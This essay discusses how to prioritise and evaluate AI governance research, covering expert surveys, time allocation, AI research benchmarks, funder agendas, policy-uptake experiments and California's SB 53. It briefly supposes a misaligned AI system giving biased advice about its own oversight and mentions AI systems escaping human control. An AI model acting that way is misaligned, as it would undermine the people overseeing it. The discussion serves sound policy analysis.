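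Averaging ratings creates another problem when experts don't share assumptions. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the policy objectives worth pursuing depend greatly on a person's overall view of how to get through the arrival of powerful AI. Suppose five experts want a worldwide halt and rate research on detecting secret training at 5, while five others want their country to win the race and rate it at 1. Detection research then averages 3. If all ten rate incident reporting at 4, it ranks above detection research, even though half of them think detection research is the better choice. A funder who has already decided to support a halt should use that half's ratings. Rethink Priorities asked about theories of victory, which makes it possible to separate ratings this way, and future surveys should do the same.

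Finally, the rankings go out of date. Someone who worked on the Rethink Priorities survey later wrote that it took place before ChatGPT and other events that "majorly changed the landscape" of AI governance work, so readers might notice odd omissions. Rethink Priorities still considered it a good overview for people with some background. O'Brien and colleagues finished collecting answers in March 2025 and reported two months later that reasoning models had already created new problems. They would like to run a continuously updated survey.

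Ratings of tractability probably go out of date faster than ratings of importance. If progress at a company like Anthropic is about twice as fast as it used to be, as METR estimated, $10 million may buy much more progress on some technical problems than it did in early 2025, but it may not buy any more progress on getting a government to cooperate.

Regular meetings are another way to keep priorities current. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a conference in May 2026 that followed a similar one in April 2025. Participants can add topics and answer each other's arguments. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the 2025 document described research directions without ranking them, so a funder would still have had to choose among them.

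### Whether to poll at all

One commenter on *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (johnswentworth, 2023) argued that surveys are the wrong way to find good goals, because a poll about a list of known goals can't reveal valuable goals and obstacles that nobody has noticed yet. In the commenter's view, finding those requires researchers to reason carefully back from an end such as surviving AI, attack their own ideas, identify the main barriers and gather information on the available options.

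The same participant thought that the people most concerned about AI risk gave the question of when powerful AI will arrive at least ten times as much attention as it deserved. If so, the question could score highly in a survey of those people just because they pay so much attention to it. The participant saw one use for surveys, letting everybody know what everybody else thinks, but considered this very different from working out the answer.

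Rethink Priorities hoped its survey would broaden the range of options people consider, help them judge how much to focus on each goal or theory of victory, and direct and improve further work on those judgements. The survey seems to have achieved the first aim. A reader exploring the field called its list of goals and responses a valuable compilation of ideas, and two training programmes put the report on their reading lists.

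The objection is strongest against the second purpose. If nobody in the field has worked out whether a goal is worth pursuing, averaging 107 opinions won't settle it, and a precise score could discourage people from trying. The objection is much weaker against the third purpose. A goal that half the experts support and half oppose is well suited to the careful reasoning the participant wanted, and a survey is an easy way to find one. Surveys can also reveal gaps in their own lists. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the original 105.

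Rethink Priorities also commissioned a rapid review of the field, in which Michael Dickens examined 34 areas. A single reviewer can explain how one choice follows from another, which an average of survey answers can't show. But even careful reasoning usually reflects the reviewer's assumptions, so readers who reject a central one may have to redo much of the work.

It makes sense to identify the decision and the options first, and then ask experts to estimate a probability instead of naming research priorities. In the audit example, a researcher would ask 20 people who have studied audits how likely the law is to be beneficial and why. If most of them said about 50%, the money should probably go to studying whether the law is good. If most said 90%, it should probably go to drafting the law better. The experts would not have to know anything about research priorities, and a funder who disagreed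 with their estimate could substitute their own and recalculate.

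## How to divide research time and choose the order

A research group with a year to spend on the audit law can divide its time between studying whether the law is good and drafting it better, and perhaps also work on a cross-cutting uncertainty. It still has to decide where to start and when to move on.

### Where to start

The main reason to start with desirability is that Green-Lowe's argument for drafting also applies to bad policies, since a finished text makes them easier to adopt too. This matters most for rules that are hard to reverse, especially when informed people disagree about whether they would do more good than harm or when legislators are eager to pass something.

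Starting with desirability can also save design work, but a quick check on implementation sometimes saves more. In an invented example, a study of whether a rule would do good takes four months and has a 40% chance of ruling the rule out. A feasibility check takes one month and has a 20% chance of ruling it out. Researchers who begin with the study need 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 months on average, while those who begin with the check need 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. It is quickest to begin with the question that has the higher chance of ruling the rule out per month of work, which is 20% for the check and 10% for the study. (This assumes that the two findings are independent and that the researchers stop once they have ruled the rule out.)

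Political opportunities are another reason to start with implementation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Officials usually negotiate a text well before leaders meet, so researchers who spend all of 2027 studying whether such a deal is desirable will probably finish too late to affect its wording. Some of the design work on chip location checks came early. Brass and Aarne published their costing in 2024, before Congress had a Chip Security Act to consider.

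Research on implementation should come first only if the policy is probably good, an opportunity to adopt it is reasonably likely, and the design will still be usable when that opportunity comes. The last condition is hard to meet in AI because a clause written for one generation of models may not suit the next.

Cross-cutting research can come first when one answer would inform many decisions. On 30 November, Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, Burnham quotes a letter he had just received from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far AI will go in building its own successors. A good answer would bear on the G20 deal, on waiting periods and on when to audit models. But decision-makers often act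 without such an answer, as Burnham is doing in seeking the deal.

So cross-cutting research should come first only if researchers can make real progress, some of the decisions will still be open when they finish, and different answers would lead to different choices. Partnership on AI's research agenda, *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, recommends a similar order to governments. It argues that the effects of AI agents are still so uncertain that policymakers should gather evidence, for instance through testbeds, rather than advance prescriptive rules. Waiting for evidence is riskier where the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

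For most projects, it is probably best to start by spending a few weeks on each kind of question. That is enough time to look for an obvious legal obstacle, read the existing evidence on whether the policy would help, and check whether the whole case depends on one uncertainty.

### How to split a year

The first month of work on a question usually achieves more than the tenth, because researchers find the easiest evidence first. A simple way to represent these diminishing returns is:

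Value of *m* months on a question = weight × ln(1 + *m*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the weight is how much the question matters, which researchers can estimate with the value-of-information methods described earlier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weights are 10 for desirability, 6 for implementation and 4 for cross-cutting research. The first month on desirability is worth 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, and the seventh about 1.3. The first month on cross-cutting research is worth about 2.8, so a researcher who has already spent six months on desirability should switch, even though desirability has the highest weight.

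The best split is the one where a little more time would add the same value to each question. If it would add more to one of them, the researcher should move time there. The value of a little more time is the weight divided by (1 + *m*), so for 12 months:

1. The three values of (1 + *m*) must be in the same ratio as the weights, 10 : 6 : 4.
2. They add up to 12 + 3 = 15, while the weights add up to 20, so each is 0.75 times its weight: 7.5, 4.5 and 3.
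3. Subtracting 1 from each gives 6.5 months for desirability, 3.5 for implementation and 2 for cross-cutting research.

If the cross-cutting answer will come too late for any decision, its weight is zero. The other two values of (1 + *m*) then add up to 14 and their weights to 16, which gives 7.75 months for desirability and 4.25 for implementation. When the timing is uncertain, the researcher can multiply the cross-cutting question's weight of 4 by the chance of finishing in time. The question is worth some time if that chance is above about 29%.

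The exact split does not matter much. The best one is worth 33.6 in total, and spending four months on each question is worth 32.2. Spending all 12 months on desirability is worth only 25.6. Since the weights are guesses, there is little point in arguing over whether a question should get three months or four, but dropping a useful question altogether can substantially reduce the total value.

The best split also depends on who is doing the work and what others have done.

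| Situation | Desirability | Implementation | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 2 months |
| Cross-cutting answer would come too late | 7.75 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Other people have already spent 5 months on desirability | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The researcher's work on implementation is worth twice as much | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

In the third row, other people have already found the easy evidence on desirability, so implementation gets the most time despite its lower weight. This assumes that their work is as good as the researcher's own and that the researcher can read it.

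The last row might describe an export lawyer whose drafts officials trust more than other people's. Speed changes the best split much less. If the lawyer instead does implementation work twice as fast, the best split gives that work 3.85 months, hardly more than before, because the lawyer also runs out of easy progress sooner. Within a team, it still makes sense for the lawyer to do the legal work and leave the rest to colleagues.

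The formula gives the amount of time for each question but not the order. If a vote might come at any moment, the researcher should always work on whatever adds most at that point. With these weights, that means spending about a month and a half on desirability and half a month on implementation before starting on the cross-cutting question.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Some projects, such as a survey that needs 200 responses or a prototype that has to work, produce nothing until they are nearly complete. If such a project needs five months, spending two on it is a waste, so a researcher should either do the whole project or leave it to someone else.

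The formula also adds the three values as if they were independent, which they aren't. If the evidence after three months suggests that the audit law is harmful, the researcher should recalculate the split instead of finishing the original plan.

Finally, the work teaches the people who do it. Stein-Perlman lists three side effects of strategy research: researchers learn about the subject, find out whether they are suited to it, and can show others that they are. Seasonal fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) spend three months on a supervised project of their choice. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The fellowship didn't necessarily cause this, since GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and many of the people it chose might have entered the field anyway. Still,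 a beginner choosing between two questions of similar value can reasonably pick the one that will teach them more.

### Which futures to work on

Research done now may help only if AI develops in a certain way. Stein-Perlman suggests that researchers ideally weight each possible future by its probability multiplied by how much better it would go if they worked on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of work would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 percentage points if transformative AI arrives soon (30% likely) and by 0.05 points if it arrives much later (60% likely). The products are 0.06 and 0.03, so early arrival gets more weight although it is half as likely.

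Stein-Perlman gives extra weight to futures that are near, neglected and open to influence. People today can foresee and affect the arrival of human-level AI better if it comes in 2050 than if it comes in the year 3000, and in the later case future generations will have centuries to work on it. The same reasoning favours futures in which important events come with little warning, because researchers can work on slower developments as they unfold.

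Work may also do more good when the outcome is in doubt. Stein-Perlman assumes that each unit of work adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of success. The effect on *p* is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. Work on any other future is 4*p*(1 − *p*) times as effective as work on a future where *p* is 50%. This factor is 0.36 when *p* is 10% or 90%, and about 0.04 when *p* is 1% or 99%.

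That calculation is easy to misuse by applying it to the average chance of success across a category of futures. If half the futures have a 1% chance of going well and the other half have a 99% chance, the average is 50%, which looks ideal. But the factor for each future is only 0.04, so work on the category would achieve very little. Stein-Perlman points this out and admits to being confused about how likely success is in different futures, so the factor deserves little weight in practice.

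Stein-Perlman also acknowledges that research rarely helps in only one future. Preparing for AI that arrives in 2030 is almost as useful if it arrives in 2031, and a better method for auditing models could help in nearly every case. Research on any one future presumably has diminishing returns too, so the field as a whole should study a range of futures even if one seems to deserve the most attention.

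A future can arrive too soon for research to influence it. If a company automates its AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, an 18-month study that begins now will finish too late. Short timelines therefore favour short projects, such as drafting a rule that an existing agency could adopt. But building an auditing profession can't be left to later researchers, because it takes years however many people work on it.

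Neglect also changes over time. Stein-Perlman was writing in February 2023, when few governments were paying attention to advanced AI, and was unsure whether much more outside attention would, on balance, reduce a researcher's relative influence or increase it by giving good proposals a larger audience. It probably increases the influence of researchers who have a finished proposal that a government is looking for, but reduces the influence of those who offer general warnings about AI, since a prime minister now gives such warnings himself.

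### What to leave for AI systems

If AI systems will soon do some research better and more cheaply than people, it may be worth postponing that research. The strongest evidence that they can do so comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposed each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. This agent was the same in every run, to separate judgement about experiments from programming skill. The eight tasks were open-ended, such as choosing data for training a language model, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

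Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions as the models, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured separately, has doubled about every 15 months and has not accelerated in the same way.

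There are good reasons to doubt that this advantage carries over to governance. Each task had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. Nobody can test 20 versions of an audit law and keep the best, and a law's effects may take years to appear. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also given their research problems, whereas much of the difficulty in governance research is choosing the question.

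AI may also be weak at interpreting evidence. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A policy researcher who treats one noisy study as proof makes the same mistake. Lack of originality is a weaker objection, because neither the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' submissions contained a truly new component.

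Judging research proposals is closer to what governance researchers do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the gap may already be smaller. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. But it suggests that in mid-2026 models were much worse at choosing research than at carrying it out.

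AI already speeds up some of the work that governance researchers do. In a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, GovAI researchers found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks they tested. At those rates, a ten-day task would take about four to seven and a half days. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving said that AI forecasters were close to matching the combined forecasts of non-experts and predicted that they would soon match or beat the best human forecasters. In its work on biological risk, GovAI found that language models had already passed thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

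Researchers can most safely postpone questions whose answers are easy to check and won't be needed for a decision soon. Surveys of existing laws, trend measurements and cost estimates fit this description fairly well. Interviews with officials don't, because officials may speak frankly only to people they trust. Nor do questions about values, where a legislator needs to know what citizens care about.

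Whether to wait for better tools also depends on the deadline. Suppose a study would take six months now, but only two months with the tools available in half a year. Waiting would save four months of labour but delay the answer by two months. That is worthwhile if the vote is in a year, but if it is in seven months, the answer would come too late.

There may also be little time between AI becoming good at governance research and the most important decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. But if anything like this happened, governments would have to settle how to oversee automated AI research before they could rely on much AI-produced research for advice. Leaving this question mostly to AI systems would also be unwise,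 since a misaligned system might give biased advice about its own oversight.

### What funders and institutes prioritise

GovAI, Coefficient Giving (the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy) and AISI have published their priorities. None of them sorts its work into the three kinds of question, so the classification in this table is approximate.

| Organisation | Kinds of question it favours | Reasons it gives |
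|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Implementation and cross-cutting | Decision-makers lack information, a full picture of their options, and expert staff |
| Coefficient Giving | All three, especially how policies would work in detail | AI could cause a catastrophe soon, and research should have concrete implications |
| AISI | Cross-cutting and technical implementation | Some risks are severe or threaten national security, and a government body is well placed to work on them |

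Much of GovAI's planned work on risk management for 2026 concerns how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union, including how to audit AI developers. Once a law has passed, research on how to implement it has a deadline and a known audience. GovAI also studies threats and economic effects, which are relevant to many decisions. For example, one of its researchers estimated what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is highly uncertain, but legislators could use it when deciding on audits, restrictions on releasing models, and security rules.

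GovAI plans to expand into the effects of automating AI research, and warns that its priorities may shift during the year. According to its *Research Fellow* job description, fellows have substantial autonomy in choosing projects, so the agenda depends on their skills and interests as well as on any central plan.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work in six areas. Five of them (technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance and law) mainly involve developing and vetting particular measures. Vetting can include asking whether a measure is desirable, and one of the suggested projects is to argue that a policy would be unfeasible or unwise to carry out. The sixth area, strategic analysis and threat modelling, is mostly cross-cutting. Coefficient Giving suggests asking whether any of the most plausible results would have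 concrete implications for strategy or policy. This is a sensible minimum test, but it is easy to pass because researchers don't have to say which decision would change or when.

The call closed in January 2026, and Coefficient Giving moved staff time towards looking for important gaps itself. Open calls tend to attract projects that researchers already want to do, so searching directly may be a better way to find neglected questions. It also makes the choice of questions depend more on the judgement of a few grantmakers.

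Unlike the other two, AISI is part of a government. AISI's 2025 *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk, including cyberattacks, criminal misuse and AI systems that escape human control, along with ways to reduce those risks. AISI aims to keep officials informed, turn findings into international standards, and help companies make their models safer. It leaves most questions about whether to adopt a particular law to others, as one would expect of a technical body that advises elected ministers. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that AISI works on solutions as well as measurement because capabilities are advancing faster than the means of controlling them. *Our priority research areas*, AISI's call for outside projects, aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't attempt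 them.

A newer call for proposals, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, starts from the decision-maker. It offered about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do, such as using their place in the chip supply chain or helping to verify agreements. Astralis argues that AI will probably be safer if more democracies shape it, and that they are running out of time to do so. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and the foundation promised final decisions within eight weeks. Successful applicants could start around the beginning of 2027, early enough to produce something for Burnham's G20 deal if they choose short projects.

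Researchers can use these priorities to see what others will probably be working on and where to find money. If several groups are already helping companies comply with California's law, another compliance guide will add less than the first did. An applicant who thinks a question has been overlooked should name the decision it would inform and the date of that decision, because funders looking for gaps need a way to tell a neglected question from an unimportant one.

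## How to check whether research changed decisions

An applicant who names a decision and its date makes a prediction that a funder can check after that date. The prediction includes a figure for uptake, which has so far been a guess, but experiments by economists give a better starting point.

### Experiments on officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling Brazilian mayors about research changes what their towns do. The researchers randomly picked 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter handed out a short brief and described trials in which such letters had raised tax payments. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

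Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which group each town was in. About 32% of the towns in the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval was about zero to 21. An invitation raised the share by only about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

Conditions were favourable because the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and the mayors trusted the host. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

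American cities had an even better reason to use the evidence, because they had helped produce it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a new letter or email, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities adopted the tested version after 27% of the trials.

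| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Result was zero or negative | 25% |
| Result was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Result was positive and significant | 30% |
| City already sent a similar letter before the trial | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Letter was new | 12% (6 of 52) |
| City staff member who worked on the trial was still there | 33% |
| That person had left | 19% |

The strength of the evidence hardly mattered, and the difference between staff who stayed and staff who left could be due to chance. Having an existing letter made a difference of 55 points, while forecasters, including academics and government workers, had expected 11. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, but a new letter needs somebody to set up a routine for sending it. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the problem,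 since 14 of the 15 staff members who mentioned a trial's results remembered them correctly. When asked what would help, city officials put priority from their leaders first and rated stronger evidence among the least useful.

Officials favour programmes with large effects when the choice is hypothetical. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 local officials in the United States to choose between imaginary programmes. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Political support added 8.9 points compared with opposition, and a fit with existing processes added 5.4. Whether the evidence came from a randomised experiment or a focus group made no clear difference. Only 0.7% of the officials contacted took part, and their choices had no real consequences, so what cities actually do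 is better evidence about uptake.

### What the experiments imply for uptake

An adoption rate overstates how often research changed decisions, because some officials would have done the same thing anyway. The cities adopted a quarter of the versions that had shown no benefit. In Brazil, about 68% of towns would not have used reminders without the session. Attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, so it changed the decision in about 15% of those towns, assuming that the mayors who came were typical and that the session discouraged no town from using reminders. Being invited changed the decision in about 6% of them.

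Uptake can be much higher when a finding fits something already under way. For the cities' existing letters, adoption was 45% when the result was not significant and 90% when it was. If 45 of every 100 would have been adopted without a significant result, such a result changed the decision in 45 of the other 55, or 82%. That estimate comes from only 21 trials.

The worked example on audits used 50% uptake for a study of whether the law is beneficial and 80% for a better clause. A clause for a bill that legislators are already writing resembles new wording for an existing letter, so 80% is defensible. The study would have to attract attention on its own, so it is more like the session in Brazil. At 15% uptake, its adjusted value falls from 2.4 to 0.7, while the clause stays at 4.0. Even 15% may be too high, because the study is useful only if it persuades Congress to drop a law it would otherwise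 pass, and these experiments mostly measured whether officials would take up something new.

AI policy differs from letters about taxes and fines in some ways that lower uptake and others that raise it. Opponents of AI rules are organised and rich. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that political groups seeking lighter regulation are spending record sums against state candidates who want tougher rules. But the article also reports that Democratic state lawmakers share and adapt bill language in a private group chat, so a good clause could reach several states at once.

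The one experiment on AI policy tested whether policymakers engage with information, but not whether they act on it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Compared with an email about the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, and nobody knows how often it affected a vote.

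### A recommendation traced into California law

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is unusually well documented. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. They published a draft report in March 2025. On 8 April, Weil, Arnold and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI responded with *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (2025). They warned that any compute threshold will become obsolete as developers find ways to do more with less compute, and pointed out that the vetoed bill had no way to update its definitions beyond an adjustment for inflation. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

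| What the comments recommended | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Use training compute as a first filter | Sets a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations |
| Review the definitions at regular intervals | Requires a review by 1 January 2027 and every year after |
| Name a capable body to update them | Names the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes |
| State the purpose that updates must serve | Says the definitions should apply to models "at the frontier" |
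| Combine compute with tests of capability | Combines compute with revenue instead |

The final version of the academics' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), deserves substantial credit for SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Before the report, the bill largely protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had championed reporting and auditing duties the year before and might have added some of them without the report. Press material from his office also says that SB 53 turns companies' voluntary commitments into law, so the companies have some claim to the credit.

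The legislature didn't follow all the advice. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, and a revenue test is a threshold of this kind.

There is much less evidence for crediting the Institute for Law & AI. Its comments came at the right time and match the law well, but the draft report had already accepted that thresholds need updating. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said that the final report incorporated public feedback, but not whose. A reviewer would have to ask the people who drafted the report and the bill whether the comments made a difference. The drafters also weakened the idea. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier versions let the attorney general change the definitions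 directly, but now the legislature has to adopt any change.

Published research deserves almost no credit for the choice of 10²⁶ as a training compute threshold. President Biden's executive order used that figure in October 2023, seven months before the best-known research case for such thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), appeared. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary.

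Researchers may still have influenced the order privately. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. The official testified only six weeks before Biden signed, when RAND was probably already helping with the draft, so the match may just mean that the same people worked on both. Cruz also had reason to exaggerate RAND's role because he was attacking the order, while RAND, whose spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations, had reason to play it down.

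President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a review that month would have concluded that nothing of it survived. Eight months later, California enacted a law with the same threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the order with showing that governments can run a reporting system based on compute, although nobody has tested whether companies' figures are accurate.

The research that mattered in California was mostly about implementation, especially which models to cover and how to keep that definition current. The answers depended partly on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, an uncertainty that affects both whether and how to act. Research on whether regulation is desirable helped shape the law's emphasis on transparency, but Newsom had already accepted the need for some regulation when he vetoed the earlier bill.

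Nobody knows yet whether the updating clause will help. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability" because it requires only a yearly report. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two models above the threshold in April 2025 and forecast about 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. The Department of Technology's first review, due on 1 January 2027, will be the first chance to see whether anyone uses the clause.

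### A review procedure

Reconstructing a decision is difficult, as the California case shows. It is much easier if the researchers wrote down beforehand what they expected.

1. Before starting, name the decision, the decision-maker, and the date by which the text will be settled.
2. Write down the current best choice and the result that would change it.
3. Ask the decision-maker or an adviser what they would do after each plausible result, and estimate uptake. Give a dated copy to somebody outside the project.
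4. After the decision, record what the decision-maker did, using the bill, rule or company policy itself.
5. Ask why. Begin with an open question, before mentioning the research, because people who have just heard about a report may be too polite to say they ignored it. Look for other explanations, such as an earlier law with the same wording.
6. Revise the uptake figures and the list of priorities. Check again after a year or two, in case the decision was reversed or copied.

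An invented record for the audit study might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Whether a Senate committee requires outside audits; text settled in June 2027 |
| Current best choice | Require them |
| Result that would change it | In 20 past audits, auditors found nothing serious that developers had missed |
| Expected uptake | 50% |
| Result of the study | Auditors found serious problems at large developers but none at small ones |
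| What the committee did | Required audits of the largest developers only |
| Reasons given | Cost to small companies; one staff member had read the study's summary |
| Revision | Study costs earlier next time; lower the uptake figure for long reports |

Research can succeed without changing the decision. In the earlier worked example, the audit study had a 56% chance of supporting the law that Congress would have passed anyway. The answers from step 3 show whether the opposite result would have changed the decision.

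A group can learn little about uptake from one project, but results from several can help it correct a bad estimate. Suppose it expected a 50% chance that decision-makers would act on each of eight projects, and they acted on one. If 50% were right and the projects were independent, the probability of one or fewer successes would be only 3.5%. A simple correction is to treat the original guess as if it came from four earlier projects, two of them successful. The new estimate is (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 8), or 25%, which halves the estimated value of similar projects in the next round.

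### Signs that priorities have gone wrong

A review of single projects can miss a problem with the whole list, so once a year it is worth looking for four signs.

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Researchers study only what is easy to measure | List everything the decision depends on and mark what nobody has studied |
| Every result supports the policy the group already favours | Compare the results with the chances of an unwelcome result written down beforehand |
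| Topics follow the funder | Have staff rank questions before they see a call for proposals, then compare the ranking with what they worked on |
| Reports arrive after the decision | Compare each publication date with the date the text was settled, not the date of the final vote |

The first problem is common in policy research. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to classify nearly 16,000 documents and found that about 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. The model may have misclassified some documents, but errors would not easily explain so large a gap. For an AI audit law, the neglected questions might be what audits cost a small company and which agency would agree to run the scheme.

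To check for the second sign, suppose a group thought each of ten studies had a 30% chance of going against its favoured policy. If the studies are independent, the chance that none does is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten favourable results would suggest that the group is choosing safe questions, leaving results unpublished or interpreting them generously. Decision-makers can add to the pressure for favourable results. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* found that policymakers who learned that a widely used programme didn't work adjusted their views but then wanted fewer experiments.

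Funding is harder to interpret because funders naturally support people who already care about the same subjects. Cruz's letter cites Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND as evidence of bias, but stronger evidence would be a group dropping a question it ranked highly, or taking up one it ranked near the bottom, soon after receiving a grant.

Whether research came too late depends on which decision it was meant to inform. The complaint about SB 53's updating clause appeared after Newsom had signed the law, too late to change the original text. But it was aimed at Congress, which was still considering a federal standard.

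### Findings to publish only in part

Some findings could help the people a rule is meant to stop. A study of chip location checks might reveal an easy way to fake a chip's location, and a study of audits might show how a developer could hide a model's dangerous ability. Researchers can publish that a weakness exists and how serious it is, and give the details only to people who can fix it.

SB 53 similarly lets developers remove details from the safety documents they publish when necessary for security or public safety, as ZwillGen explains. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a route for the most sensitive findings. If a developer reported that a model could find flaws in the software behind critical infrastructure, a coordinator would pass the report to the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency would verify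 the report and arrange for the model to help find the flaws so that operators could repair them.

Secrecy makes a finding harder to check, and "too dangerous to publish" can be an excuse for hiding an unwelcome result. Researchers can reduce both problems by agreeing on the rules for withholding details before they know the results, and by letting an independent expert read the full version. They should also set a date for reconsidering what they withheld, because a weakness may be safe to describe once engineers have fixed it. The review record should list who received the details and what they did in response, even if that part stays private.

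### People and trust

Checking only for matching text will miss most of what is valuable under Dafoe's field-building model. DellaVigna and colleagues found some evidence of such effects when they asked about them. Some cities that had dropped a tested letter used its ideas elsewhere, and others later ran their own trials. Unlike adoption of the letter itself, this wider use was more common after trials with larger effects, although the evidence comes from what city staff happened to mention.

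Anka Reuel, who helped write the final report in California, had co-led the map of unsolved technical problems in AI governance a year earlier. That work presumably made her a better adviser, so it could have helped even if no clause in SB 53 matches the map. The Institute for Law & AI sent its comments three weeks after the draft appeared, drawing on research its staff had already done. A review of that research in 2024 would have found no effect on the law.

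Reviewers can look for these effects by recording where former staff work, which officials ask for advice without prompting, and whether those officials ask again. Groups should predict these benefits before a project starts, as they predict uptake, so that they can't justify an unused study afterwards by calling it good training.

Some effects of research take decades to judge. In *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi proposes studying whether the experts who advised on American nuclear strategy after 1945 changed it, and how they could have had more influence. Historians can compare the experts' advice with government archives, but reviewers of today's AI research won't have comparable archives for many years.
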